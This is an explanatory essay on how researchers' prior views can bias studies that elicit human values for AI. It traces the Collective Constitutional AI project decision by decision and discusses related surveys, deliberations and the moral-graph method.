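# How to keep researchers' own views out of studies of human values for AI

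## What these studies do, and what it means for an analyst to bias them

Value elicitation means asking or observing people to learn what they think matters and how an AI system should behave as a result. AI companies and academic researchers do it because developers have to settle questions that engineering cannot answer, such as how a chatbot should handle a political dispute or how far an AI agent may act without asking its user. The people who run these studies have their own opinions on such questions, and because they write the questions, sort the answers and draft the conclusions, those opinions can enter results that readers take to be the participants' views.

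Most of the studies are interviews, surveys or deliberations. In an interview study, participants answer open questions in their own words. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users during one week in December 2025. In a survey, researchers decide in advance what participants respond to and how they can answer. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot replies to each prompt they saw. In a deliberation, participants learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups before giving their opinions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 at which 503 people from the United States and India considered how AI agents should behave.

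The results feed into decisions. OpenAI used its survey to revise the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic says its interviews inform how it builds Claude. Six companies took part in the Stanford forum, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists guardrails and user controls among the product and policy decisions that participants discussed. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, researchers used public input to draw up a constitution, a written set of principles for a model's behaviour, and then trained a model on it.

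### From recruitment to rules

Whatever its form, a study passes through seven stages: choosing participants, defining "value", asking questions, moderating, coding, aggregating, and writing rules or recommendations. Researchers often move back and forth between them. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI and public space, treats a similar chain, from interviews to training an image model, as an "audit structure" that keeps the links between stages visible and open to revision. These links matter because each stage can use only what the previous stage let through; a coder, for example, cannot recover an opinion that no question invited.

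Recruitment limits whose views a study can include. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account but no one else, and OpenAI required its participants to read English.

Researchers then have to decide what counts as a value, but they often skip this step. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in, typically a choice between two chatbot replies. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and likewise found that definitions varied and were often shallow, which leaves developers to interpret vague words. Both reviews depend on interpretation too. One person did the coding for McKinlay and colleagues. Smart and colleagues based their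 scoring questions on their own critique of the field, and pairs of their annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

When researchers ask people about their values, they choose the wording, the order and the options to offer. Anthropic's interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", and only later asked what might go wrong. OpenAI wrote its prompts in advance, around principles in its Model Spec that it thought people could plausibly see as subjective. Participants therefore had little opportunity to object to a principle that the company regarded as settled. A question can also be based on a theory of value, for instance that values are individual preferences that a person can rank.

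Moderating covers what happens between the question and the recorded answer, such as follow-up questions, the order of speakers and the information people receive. Many of Anthropic's interviewees began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped productivity would bring them, they named other things, such as time with their families. The follow-up may have drawn out what they really wanted, or it may have nudged them towards a more admirable answer, and a reader cannot tell which from the transcript alone. In the Stanford forum, the moderators influenced participants partly through the briefing materials, which outside academics and non-profit groups checked for balance.

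Coding means labelling passages of text with categories so that researchers can count or compare them. A codebook lists the categories and the rules for applying them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was by far the most common demand, at 49% of respondents. Under that label, some people wanted cited sources, some wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims without censorship. A finer codebook would have divided the same answers into several smaller demands, some of them in conflict. The researchers had adapted an existing codebook by adding two categories and altering three, including "social order", which they turned into a category about restrictions on AI.

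Aggregating turns many answers into one result. Anthropic's system assigned each interviewee one main hope but any number of concerns, which is part of the reason the top concern (unreliability, 26.7%) looks more widespread than the top hope (professional excellence, 18.8%). Voting rules have similar effects. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten projects the company funded. In one, each session included a few people who strongly objected to any limits on what an assistant may answer, and majority voting overrode them. Another team devised a way to report several distinct positions side by side.

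In the last stage, someone writes the rule. OpenAI tried two methods for its 2025 survey. An AI model proposed changes to the Model Spec, and a researcher separately proposed changes after reading the responses as a whole. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Company reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside.

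### Misstatement and dependence on the analyst

An analyst here is anyone whose choices shape a study's result, whether a designer, interviewer, moderator, coder, statistician or author, or an AI model doing one of these jobs. A prior view is what an analyst believed or wanted to be true about the question before seeing the data. Interpretive bias is a systematic shift in the result caused by the analysts' prior views.

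That definition covers two faults. The first is misstatement, where the result differs from what the participants meant. The second is dependence on the analyst, where the result would change if someone with different prior views ran the same procedure.

Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose participants ask for AI to be "safe" and mean that it should not leak their data, but every available analyst, regardless of politics, takes "safe" to mean free of offensive content. The report would misstate what the participants meant, whichever of these analysts wrote it. Now suppose a participant asks for AI to be "fair" without having thought about whether that means equal treatment or extra help for the disadvantaged. Two analysts may categorize this answer differently because of their own convictions. The result then depends on the analyst, even though neither has contradicted anything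 the participant had in mind.

OpenAI's survey was vulnerable to both. The company did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also compared the participants' rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec to the same replies. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, but OpenAI warns that results can depend on which model does the ranking.

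To detect misstatement, a researcher needs something to compare the result with. Sometimes participants can help by saying whether a label or a proposed rule matches what they meant. This works fairly well for the meaning of a sentence, but less well for the values of a whole population, which may not have settled on an answer. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher to argue that values "are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered" and that communities settle what they care about by deliberating. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. The paper's argument seems strongest for matters people have barely considered, such as how much an AI agent may do unsupervised, and weaker for convictions they have held for decades.

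Researchers can test whether a study's results depend on the analyst by giving the same transcripts and instructions to analysts with different prior views. If the results differ by more than chance would produce, part of the result came from the analysts, whatever the participants truly think.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, applied this logic to the procedure of a deliberation. The researchers ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents, each representing an invented person, divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. They randomised how each agent behaved, when it spoke and which model it ran on. They then scored how close the group's budget came to the one each person had wanted by subtracting half the sum of the differences between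 the two from 100. If a person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which sum to 40, so the score is 80.

Agents had more influence when they spoke later or had instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. Instructions to argue from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues could establish this without anyone knowing the correct budget. However, they simulated the discussions and varied the procedure, not the analysts' prior views, so the experiment supports the method of testing but doesn't estimate how far human analysts shift a result.

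### A model of the error

A simple equation helps to keep the sources of error apart:

analyst j's result = what participants hold + shared bias + j's own bias + random error

Shared bias is the interpretive bias that all the analysts in a study have in common. An analyst's own bias is her consistent departure from this shared bias. It would reappear if she repeated the work, unlike random error, which comes from slips, fatigue and borderline cases that could have gone either way. The equation assumes that participants hold definite views, which is doubtful for questions they have never considered.

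Suppose that exactly 50% of participants want a chatbot to refuse to give personal medical advice, and that five analysts each estimate this share from the same transcripts. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Analyst | What participants hold | Shared bias | Own bias | Random error | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | +10 | −1 | −1 | 58 |
| B | 50 | +10 | −2 | +1 | 59 |
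| C | 50 | +10 | +1 | −1 | 60 |
| D | 50 | +10 | 0 | +1 | 61 |
| E | 50 | +10 | +2 | 0 | 62 |

In a real study, only the last column is visible. The estimates look reassuring because they lie within four points of one another. They average 60%, and the usual 95% confidence interval for that average, the range a statistician would report as plausible, runs from about 58% to 62%. But every analyst is wrong by roughly ten points, and the interval is far from the true value.

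Averaging does some good. Own biases and random errors point in different directions, so they tend to cancel, and in this example they cancel exactly. The shared ten points remain. More generally, if a team draws n analysts independently from a larger pool, the expected squared error of their average is

(shared bias)² + v/n

where v is the variance that own bias and random error produce together. With a shared bias of 10 and v of 2.5, as in the table, five analysts give 100.5 and fifty give 100.05. Forty-five extra analysts have bought almost nothing.

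Two analysts' results contain participants' views and the shared bias in equal amounts, so subtracting one result from the other removes both. Comparing analysts can therefore reveal whether results depend on the analyst, even when nobody knows the true answer, but it cannot reveal bias the analysts share. The five reports would be identical if the true share were 60% and the analysts had no shared bias.

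A researcher can tell an analyst's own bias from random error by having the same analyst repeat the work, because only the bias will recur consistently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did not report such a repeat, but they judged that their two human coders disagreed mainly because each had a stable and different understanding of certain categories, such as "customisation". Their AI coder applied labels more freely than the human coder did and produced systematically higher counts. Both patterns look more like own bias than random error. One analyst's tendency can also spread to another. In a small example from the same study, the main human coder saw the AI's labels before making her own full pass, and she noted that this had probably made her more alert to one category, "obedient".

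Bias shared by one set of analysts may not be shared by another, so comparing teams can expose some of it. Suppose the five analysts in the table all favoured strict limits on chatbots, and a second team that opposes such limits reads the same transcripts and reports an average of 52%. The eight-point gap shows that some of what the first team had in common came from its outlook. These numbers could result if the first team's prior view raised its average by four points, the second team's lowered its average by four, and something both teams shared, perhaps the same leading codebook, raised both by six. Averaging the two teams' results would then give 56%, still six points too high. The gap also doesn't show which team is nearer the truth, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between them is right.

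### Sampling and noise

The equation starts from what the participants hold, whether or not they resemble the wider public. Anthropic's interviewees were active Claude users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and some of the teams in OpenAI's grant programme found that people they recruited online leaned more optimistic about AI. A neutral analyst would report that optimism accurately and still mislead anyone who wanted to know what the public thinks. Recruiting different people or weighting the answers might help, but passing the transcripts to a second analyst would not. The day after publishing its interview study, Anthropic corrected its statement that 67% of "people" view AI positively, changing "people" to "interviewees".

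Prior views can also affect recruitment, as when a researcher who expects enthusiasm looks for participants where enthusiasts gather. The analyst's views cause this error, but it is in the sample, so coding the answers carefully can't correct it.

Ordinary noise is the easiest of these problems to reduce, and published margins of error usually measure little else. For the first wave of its Anthropic Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov, with a national margin of sampling error of ±0.6 percentage points. That margin covers chance variation in who ended up in the sample, but not Anthropic's choice of 17 hopes and 20 harms for people to pick from, or its rule that anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale counted as worried. By that rule, 64% of Americans worry about AI taking jobs. A stricter cut-off could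 have produced a much lower figure with an equally narrow margin. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked the rule to reach a particular answer, but researchers' prior views could influence results through such a choice, and a larger sample would not reveal it.

A safeguard against interpretive bias therefore helps only to the extent that it can detect the kind of error present. Researchers can check a result with a second coder, a repeated analysis, a return visit to the participants or a rival team, and each check compares the result with something different. Which of these checks detect bias that analysts share, which detect one analyst's own bias, and which detect only random error?

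## One study traced decision by decision: Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They turned the answers into a constitution of 75 principles and trained a model on it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists the "subjective judgment calls" the team made, and a 2024 paper of the same name by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues gives the numbers behind them. The team also released the votes and its code, so outsiders can examine how a researcher's prior view could have affected each decision.

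The project used Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI model repeatedly compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers then train the chatbot on those choices. At the time, Claude's constitution consisted of 58 principles that Anthropic's employees had written. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

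### Participants and seed statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest in AI than discussing it and reading about it. The screen probably kept out many people with little interest in AI, and no later step could recover their views. Researchers could repeat the study with unscreened participants and a short lesson on chatbots, although the team had already tried other ways of educating people without solving the problem.

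Participants used Polis, an open-source platform that shows short statements one at a time. People vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and they can add statements for others to vote on. The team required everyone to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The researchers give the average as 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

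The team wrote the first 21 statements, called "seeds", seven of which were inspired by Anthropic's constitution. The rest covered a range of views, including that AI should prioritise marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when content is offensive. The researchers labelled candidate seeds by type, such as "potentially controversial", and aimed for a fairly even spread.

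Huang and colleagues argue that the seeds probably made no material difference. After moderation there were 275 statements, and only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see the seeds.

This argument leaves out that the seeds were also candidates for the constitution. Nine of the 21 are in the final text, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements from participants. They include five of the seven that came from Anthropic's constitution, such as "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". About one in eight of the public's principles therefore contains the researchers' wording. Participants voted for these statements, but agreeing with someone else's statement is weaker evidence of what a person cares about than raising the matter unprompted.

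The seeds could also have influenced what participants wrote. When voting opened, the 21 seeds were the only statements, so the first participants had to vote on all of them before they could add their own. Later participants saw what the first ones had written. The team had introduced seeds because people in the pilots wrote unsuitable statements without them. Perhaps the seeds affected only the format of people's statements and not their opinions, but the researchers did not test this.

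Polis also does not show statements in a neutral order. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and the platform's source code. From 2018 to early 2025, the software was designed to favour new statements and those that earlier voters had agreed with. A statement whose ten votes were all agreements had 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one whose ten votes were all disagreements. A popular seed statement could therefore have kept reaching people long after the first few voters, although the preference for new statements would have reduced this effect.

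There are reasons not to exaggerate the effect. None of the eight seeds labelled "potentially controversial" reached the constitution, so the seeds did not bring in an obvious political position. Seeds also had no special advantage in the vote. Nine of the 21 (43%) were included, and slightly under half of all statements scored above the eventual cut-off. Across the conversations that Gelauff studied, a majority of participants agreed with 70% of seeds, compared with 84% of participants' statements. Participants might also have submitted some of the nine themselves. Because moderators removed duplicates, they could have kept a seed's wording and removed a participant's version of the same idea.

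Anyone with the released data could measure the seeds' direct contribution by rebuilding the constitution without them. To measure how the seeds influenced what people wrote, researchers would need to recruit new participants and give some of them different seeds.

### From 1,127 statements to 275

CIP alone moderated the submissions, using criteria it had set beforehand with Anthropic. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased, technically infeasible, or about product features rather than values. Where possible, it rewrote statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users". It still rejected about three-quarters of the submissions, compared with the roughly 45% that organisers rejected in Gelauff's conversations.

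Setting criteria beforehand makes it harder for a moderator to invent a reason to remove a statement she dislikes, but applying a criterion like "irrelevant" still takes a lot of judgement. CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. The person who wrote it may have meant that an AI's duty to the public can outweigh its loyalty to its user, which is a value even if a 2023 chatbot could not act on it. An AI agent with access to email could, so moderators today might decide differently. CIP also removed a statement that asked for AI to be "restricted from those with a criminal record" and for limits on illegal uses. A moderator who thinks of a chatbot mainly as a service to its user would naturally consider both statements out of scope, while one who worries most about crime might keep them. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but an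 outsider could check the other removals for one.

CIP also applied the infeasibility criterion inconsistently. It removed "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because changing the constitution could not make the model up to date. Yet the final constitution includes a principle about learning from mistakes, which the model could not do either. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve". The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly replied that it could not.

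Gelauff offers some reassurance about moderation in general. Rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes drew more passes than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests moderators mainly remove statements participants find unclear or irrelevant, rather than unpopular opinions. The result doesn't show whether moderators remove opinions they personally dislike. To test this, people with opposing politics could apply CIP's criteria to the original 1,127 statements without seeing its decisions, since the team released the data from before and after processing.

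### Opinion groups and group-aware consensus

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used group-aware consensus, a measure from Polis that rewards agreement across groups with different opinions.

Polis first groups participants by how they voted. It arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions in which participants' votes differ most, and places each person on a map along those directions. K-means clustering then divides the people on the map into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Huang and colleagues ended up with two groups.

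The score for a statement s is then

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

with one factor for each group. Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Passing lowers the score just as disagreeing does. A statement that one group strongly opposes gets a low score however popular it is elsewhere, which protects minorities from being outvoted. Each group counts equally, regardless of its size.

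For this reason, changing the number of groups can reverse the ranking of two statements. Suppose 95% of the first group and 78% of the second agree with statement A, while 86% of both groups agree with statement B. The second group is then split into two smaller groups, each with the same agreement rates as before.

| Statement | Agreement in first group | Agreement in second group | Score with two groups | Score after the split |
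|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.741 | 0.578 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.740 | 0.636 |

A narrowly beats B when there are two groups but loses clearly when there are three, even though nobody has changed a vote. Splitting the second group in two makes its agreement count twice, and that group prefers B.

B would still overtake A if A had started somewhat further ahead. After this kind of split, A keeps its lead only if its original score was more than b/a times B's, where a and b are the second group's levels of agreement with A and B. Here b/a is 0.86/0.78, so A's score had to be more than about 10% higher than B's. Even with unanimous support in the first group, A would fall from 0.780 before the split to 0.608 after it, below B's 0.636.

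The number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis chooses between two and five, so it cannot report a single group, even when participants agree on almost everything. It also updates the groups throughout a conversation, starting each time from the previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on the order of events. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the same number as Polis in 70, more in 33 and fewer in nine. Gelauff claims only that the numbers differ, not that the new ones are better. A larger conversation doesn't necessarily produce more groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and Polis reported five groups, compared with two among the 1,002 Americans.

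Huang and colleagues published their own calculations, so their groups may be easier to reproduce than those in an ordinary Polis report. They chose group-aware consensus partly to limit their own discretion, and nothing suggests that they picked two groups to favour particular statements. However, an analyst who tried several groupings and kept the one whose results looked most sensible would be letting their own views influence the outcome. A rerun could, with little work, calculate the ranking with two, three, four and five groups and report which principles are kept in every version. The number of groups matters beyond the 2023 study because CIP's *Community Models*, a later framework for communities that want to write their own constitutions, also uses group-aware consensus.

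### A cut-off from the developer's constitution

The ranking didn't determine how many of the public's statements to include, so the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the top statements until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Two people separately divided the statements into ideas and then settled their differences by discussion.

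The team matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution because it was using Anthropic's training method unchanged and thought the method more likely to work with a constitution of similar length and density. But this meant that the developer's document determined how much of the public's list was included. The researchers acknowledged that there was no "true" reference point. They could have matched the number of principles instead, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

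Many statements scored close to the cut-off, since the median score was 0.70. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements and two equal groups, each statement would have had about 70 votes per group. A statement with 85% agreement in both groups would then score 0.7225, almost exactly at the cut-off, with a standard error of about 0.05. A different sample of Americans could easily have moved it to either side. Anyone rerunning the analysis could estimate this ordinary sampling noise by repeatedly drawing random samples of the participants and counting how often each statement passes.

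Selecting for consensus has a more systematic effect, because it excludes whatever the public disagrees about. The researchers gave two examples of "conflicting public statements" that were left out because they lacked agreement across groups. One placed the common good above individual rights, and the other placed individual liberty above collective welfare. Participants did divide over them, but both were seed statements written by the researchers.

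Consensus also favours statements that are too vague to oppose. The final constitution includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". People with opposite politics could support these principles yet want different responses, so what the principles mean in practice depends on the AI model that applies them.

Huang and colleagues concluded that participants largely agreed about how chatbots should behave, and suggested that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides". They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 80% agree and 5% disagree. But statements on Polis usually draw more agreement than disagreement. This was true of 82% of statements in Gelauff's 119 conversations, which covered many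 subjects. The low polarisation may therefore be due as much to the platform, the moderation and the vagueness of the statements as to any consensus about AI.

### Merging and rewording

Next, three people separately merged similar statements and then agreed on a final version. They wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's statements. But merging also affects an idea's weight, because an idea that takes up more principles has more influence on training. Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. Thirteen statements about honesty and accuracy became eight, including separate ones for being truthful, not lying and never providing misinformation. The public did submit more statements about honesty, but a team more concerned about discrimination than about misinformation might have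 written more principles about discrimination and fewer about honesty.

Nobody voted on the merged wording. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and said the team was unsure whether it had made the right choice. For most of the merged principles, Huang and colleagues published a table showing the original statements alongside the result, so readers can judge the merging for themselves. In one entry, the table mistakenly lists statements about asking users for clarification next to the principle about accepting people of all races, ages and religions. A reader would have to check the released data to find what participants actually wrote for that principle.

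Three people who work separately before comparing notes can catch slips and individual quirks. They are less likely to catch a bias they share, particularly as the four people who led the project also carried out this stage together. The coders' consensus therefore does not show that someone outside the team would have agreed. The researchers also did not report how often the three had agreed before their discussion.

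They then reworded each statement to begin with "Choose the response that…", changing as little as possible. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This format turns rules into comparisons. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation". The original prohibits misinformation outright, whatever the intention, but under the new version the model only has to choose whichever of two responses seems less intended to mislead. Two principles, about self-harm and illegal acts, kept a separate instruction beginning "Do NOT choose". A researcher's prior view could affect which prohibitions remain absolute, even if she thinks she is only adjusting the grammar.

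Anthropic considered a template that would have left every statement intact: "Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X". It rejected this because the result would have differed in style from a constitution it knew would work. Researchers could test how much the decision mattered without training another model. They could have an AI model choose between the same pairs of responses under both wordings and count how often its choice changed.

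Rewording a public statement may change how a model behaves, even when the editor doesn't intend to change the statement's meaning. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, had an AI model apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations for which people's preferred responses were already known. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched people's preferences better than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". But when they trained models on a constitution, the models followed the negatively worded principles better.

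### Comparing the result with Anthropic's constitution

The best-known finding is that the two constitutions overlap by roughly 50% in their concepts. The authors judged this themselves by separately labeling each principle with one or two words, looking for matches and discussing difficult cases. For example, they decided that a public principle against sexual harassment just about matched an Anthropic principle against "insulting, harassing, or hateful" responses.

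A prior view could push this figure in either direction, by leading someone to look for similarities that show Anthropic had already understood the public, or for differences that show public input adds something new. The organisers cared how the project turned out. In its announcement, CIP wrote, "We'd call this a success!" A fairer test would show outsiders the principles in random order, without saying which constitution each came from, and ask them to find the matches.

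Part of the overlap comes from the seeds. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the two constitutions together, and its first example of a similar public principle, about respecting human rights, is a seed the team based on Anthropic's own constitution. Leaving out the five seeds from Anthropic's constitution would lower the overlap modestly, from 50% to about 46%, if all five counted as matches and the team measured overlap as a share of the 75 public principles.

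The seeds are a bigger problem for Huang and colleagues' finding that the public constitution was largely "self-generated", unlike Anthropic's, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They mentioned one exception, a principle that resembles Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But the public principles about human rights and about torture and slavery also go back to the Universal Declaration, through Anthropic's constitution and the seeds.

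The researchers also had to decide how to describe the two models, one trained on the public's constitution and the other on Anthropic's. In 2023, Anthropic reported that people had found them equally harmless, with no significant difference. In the 2024 paper, the public's model scored 0 for harmlessness and Anthropic's scored 22, a gap the paper calls only just statistically significant. On this scale, a 22-point lead means that the higher-scoring model should win about 53% of comparisons. The difference is small, but it doesn't match the abstract, which calls the models equivalent on this evaluation. Readers can see the discrepancy only because the researchers published the scores.

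### How later projects got from answers to rules

For its 2025 survey about its Model Spec, OpenAI used AI models to do much of the work that people had done in 2023. In the automated method, a model proposed changes to the text, and OpenAI kept those that brought an AI ranker's rankings closer to the participants' when the ranker applied the revised text. One version of the method used large batches of conversations, and another used one conversation at a time. Their proposals overlapped substantially, so batch size probably mattered little. But both versions relied on the ranker's interpretation of the Model Spec, so their agreement does not show whether that interpretation was biased.

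When a researcher proposed a change, OpenAI had a model check whether the participants' written explanations supported it, contradicted it or did not address it. This could catch a researcher who read her own opinion into the answers, as long as the model did not make the same mistake. In the final stage, OpenAI's internal reviews weighed the public's preferences against its safety policy, product plans and practical constraints, and OpenAI was less willing to change rules higher up in the Model Spec's hierarchy. This stage is harder for outsiders to examine. They could use the survey data OpenAI released to write their own proposals, but they could not repeat the review.

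In January 2026, a team at OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used criteria from the same survey and made part of the process easier to inspect. For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could also write and rate their own. AI models removed unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The team published this full set and a condensed version, in which AI models, with human review, had merged the criteria and kept at most four compatible ones per prompt.

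Because both versions are available, a reader can see what the condensing left out. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full set, the model should stick to the economic advantages and avoid moral commentary unless asked. Under another, it should assess the effects on gender equality. The condensed version keeps the criterion on gender equality and drops the restriction. Perhaps participants rated the criterion on gender equality more highly, but a reader who thinks a chatbot should answer only the question asked would want to check, and can do so with the full set.

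Hitzig and colleagues also recruited 982 participants, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores under the criteria, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the criteria capture something about what people want. However, the full and condensed versions predicted participants' choices almost equally well, so this test could not show whether the team had kept the right four criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria may have influenced participants, that the AI models' own tendencies may have affected the merging, and that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

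Outsiders can use the released data to check these results, but no outside group appears to have published a new version of the 2023 constitution from the original votes, or a new set of Model Spec proposals from OpenAI's data. The closest attempt is by Kyrychenko and colleagues, who collected principles from several sources for their experiments. They left out the public constitution because researchers had modified the participants' statements to create it. Instead, they took the 20 original statements that people had agreed with most and the 20 they had disagreed with most, and used an AI model to reword them along with the rest of their collection. When they checked the reworded collection by hand, 88.5% needed no changes. Because they selected and reworded statements for a different purpose, their work does not show whether a second team would have produced similar principles to the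 original 75 from the same 1,127 submissions.

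## Writing the questions and running the conversations

Outsiders can use the released votes to redo the 2023 project's grouping, cut-off and merging, but they cannot ask its 1,002 participants a different question. If a designer's prior view affects the wording, the answer options or the follow-ups, the effect is already in the transcripts and becomes part of the bias that everyone who codes them shares. Researchers can measure this effect only by varying the questions or the interviewer, so they have to plan the comparison before they collect data.

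### An interview built on a theory of value

Study designers first decide what will count as a value, often without saying so. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) stated their definition in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and based a method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on it.

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them as more than a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend might want one that is open and one that suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes. Klingefjord and colleagues make this more precise by defining a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to in a certain kind of choice, where the person sees paying attention to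 them as part of living well.

This definition excludes much of what people say when a researcher asks about their values. "Abortion is murder" counts as a slogan, which may or may not have a value behind it, and "freedom" is too vague to guide a model. The definition also separates values that share a name. Among people who value honesty, one may pay attention to the limits of her evidence, another to ways a listener could misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself.

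Participants chose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do, a parent asked how to make a 10-year-old behave, and a user asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a rule or slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask for a personal story, or about someone the participant admired. Once it had a list of things the participant paid attention to, it checked that these things mattered for their own sake.

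A second prompt turned the list into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a few bullet points. Before showing a new card, the system searched for an existing one that seemed to express the same value. If it found a match, the participant saw the existing card instead and said how well it fitted.

Participants then judged which values were wiser. In this method, value B is wiser than value A in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about invented people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows make up the "moral graph".

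The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the winning values. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly. If participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the arrow from B to A also raises D's ranking, even though nobody compared B with D.

The researchers tried this with 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. Two comparison groups of 300 used Polis, the voting platform from the 2023 project, and gave lower ratings on every relevant question.

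### What approval of a card shows

High ratings are some evidence that the cards don't misstate participants' views, since people would probably object to a card that contradicted them. But the method can only produce cards, and participants could not say whether they would have preferred something else.

In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a participant began by saying that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. An AI rated this the most ideological of all the opening messages about abortion. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she described how frightened she had been when she once thought she was pregnant and how her faith had matured since. The chatbot then offered a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

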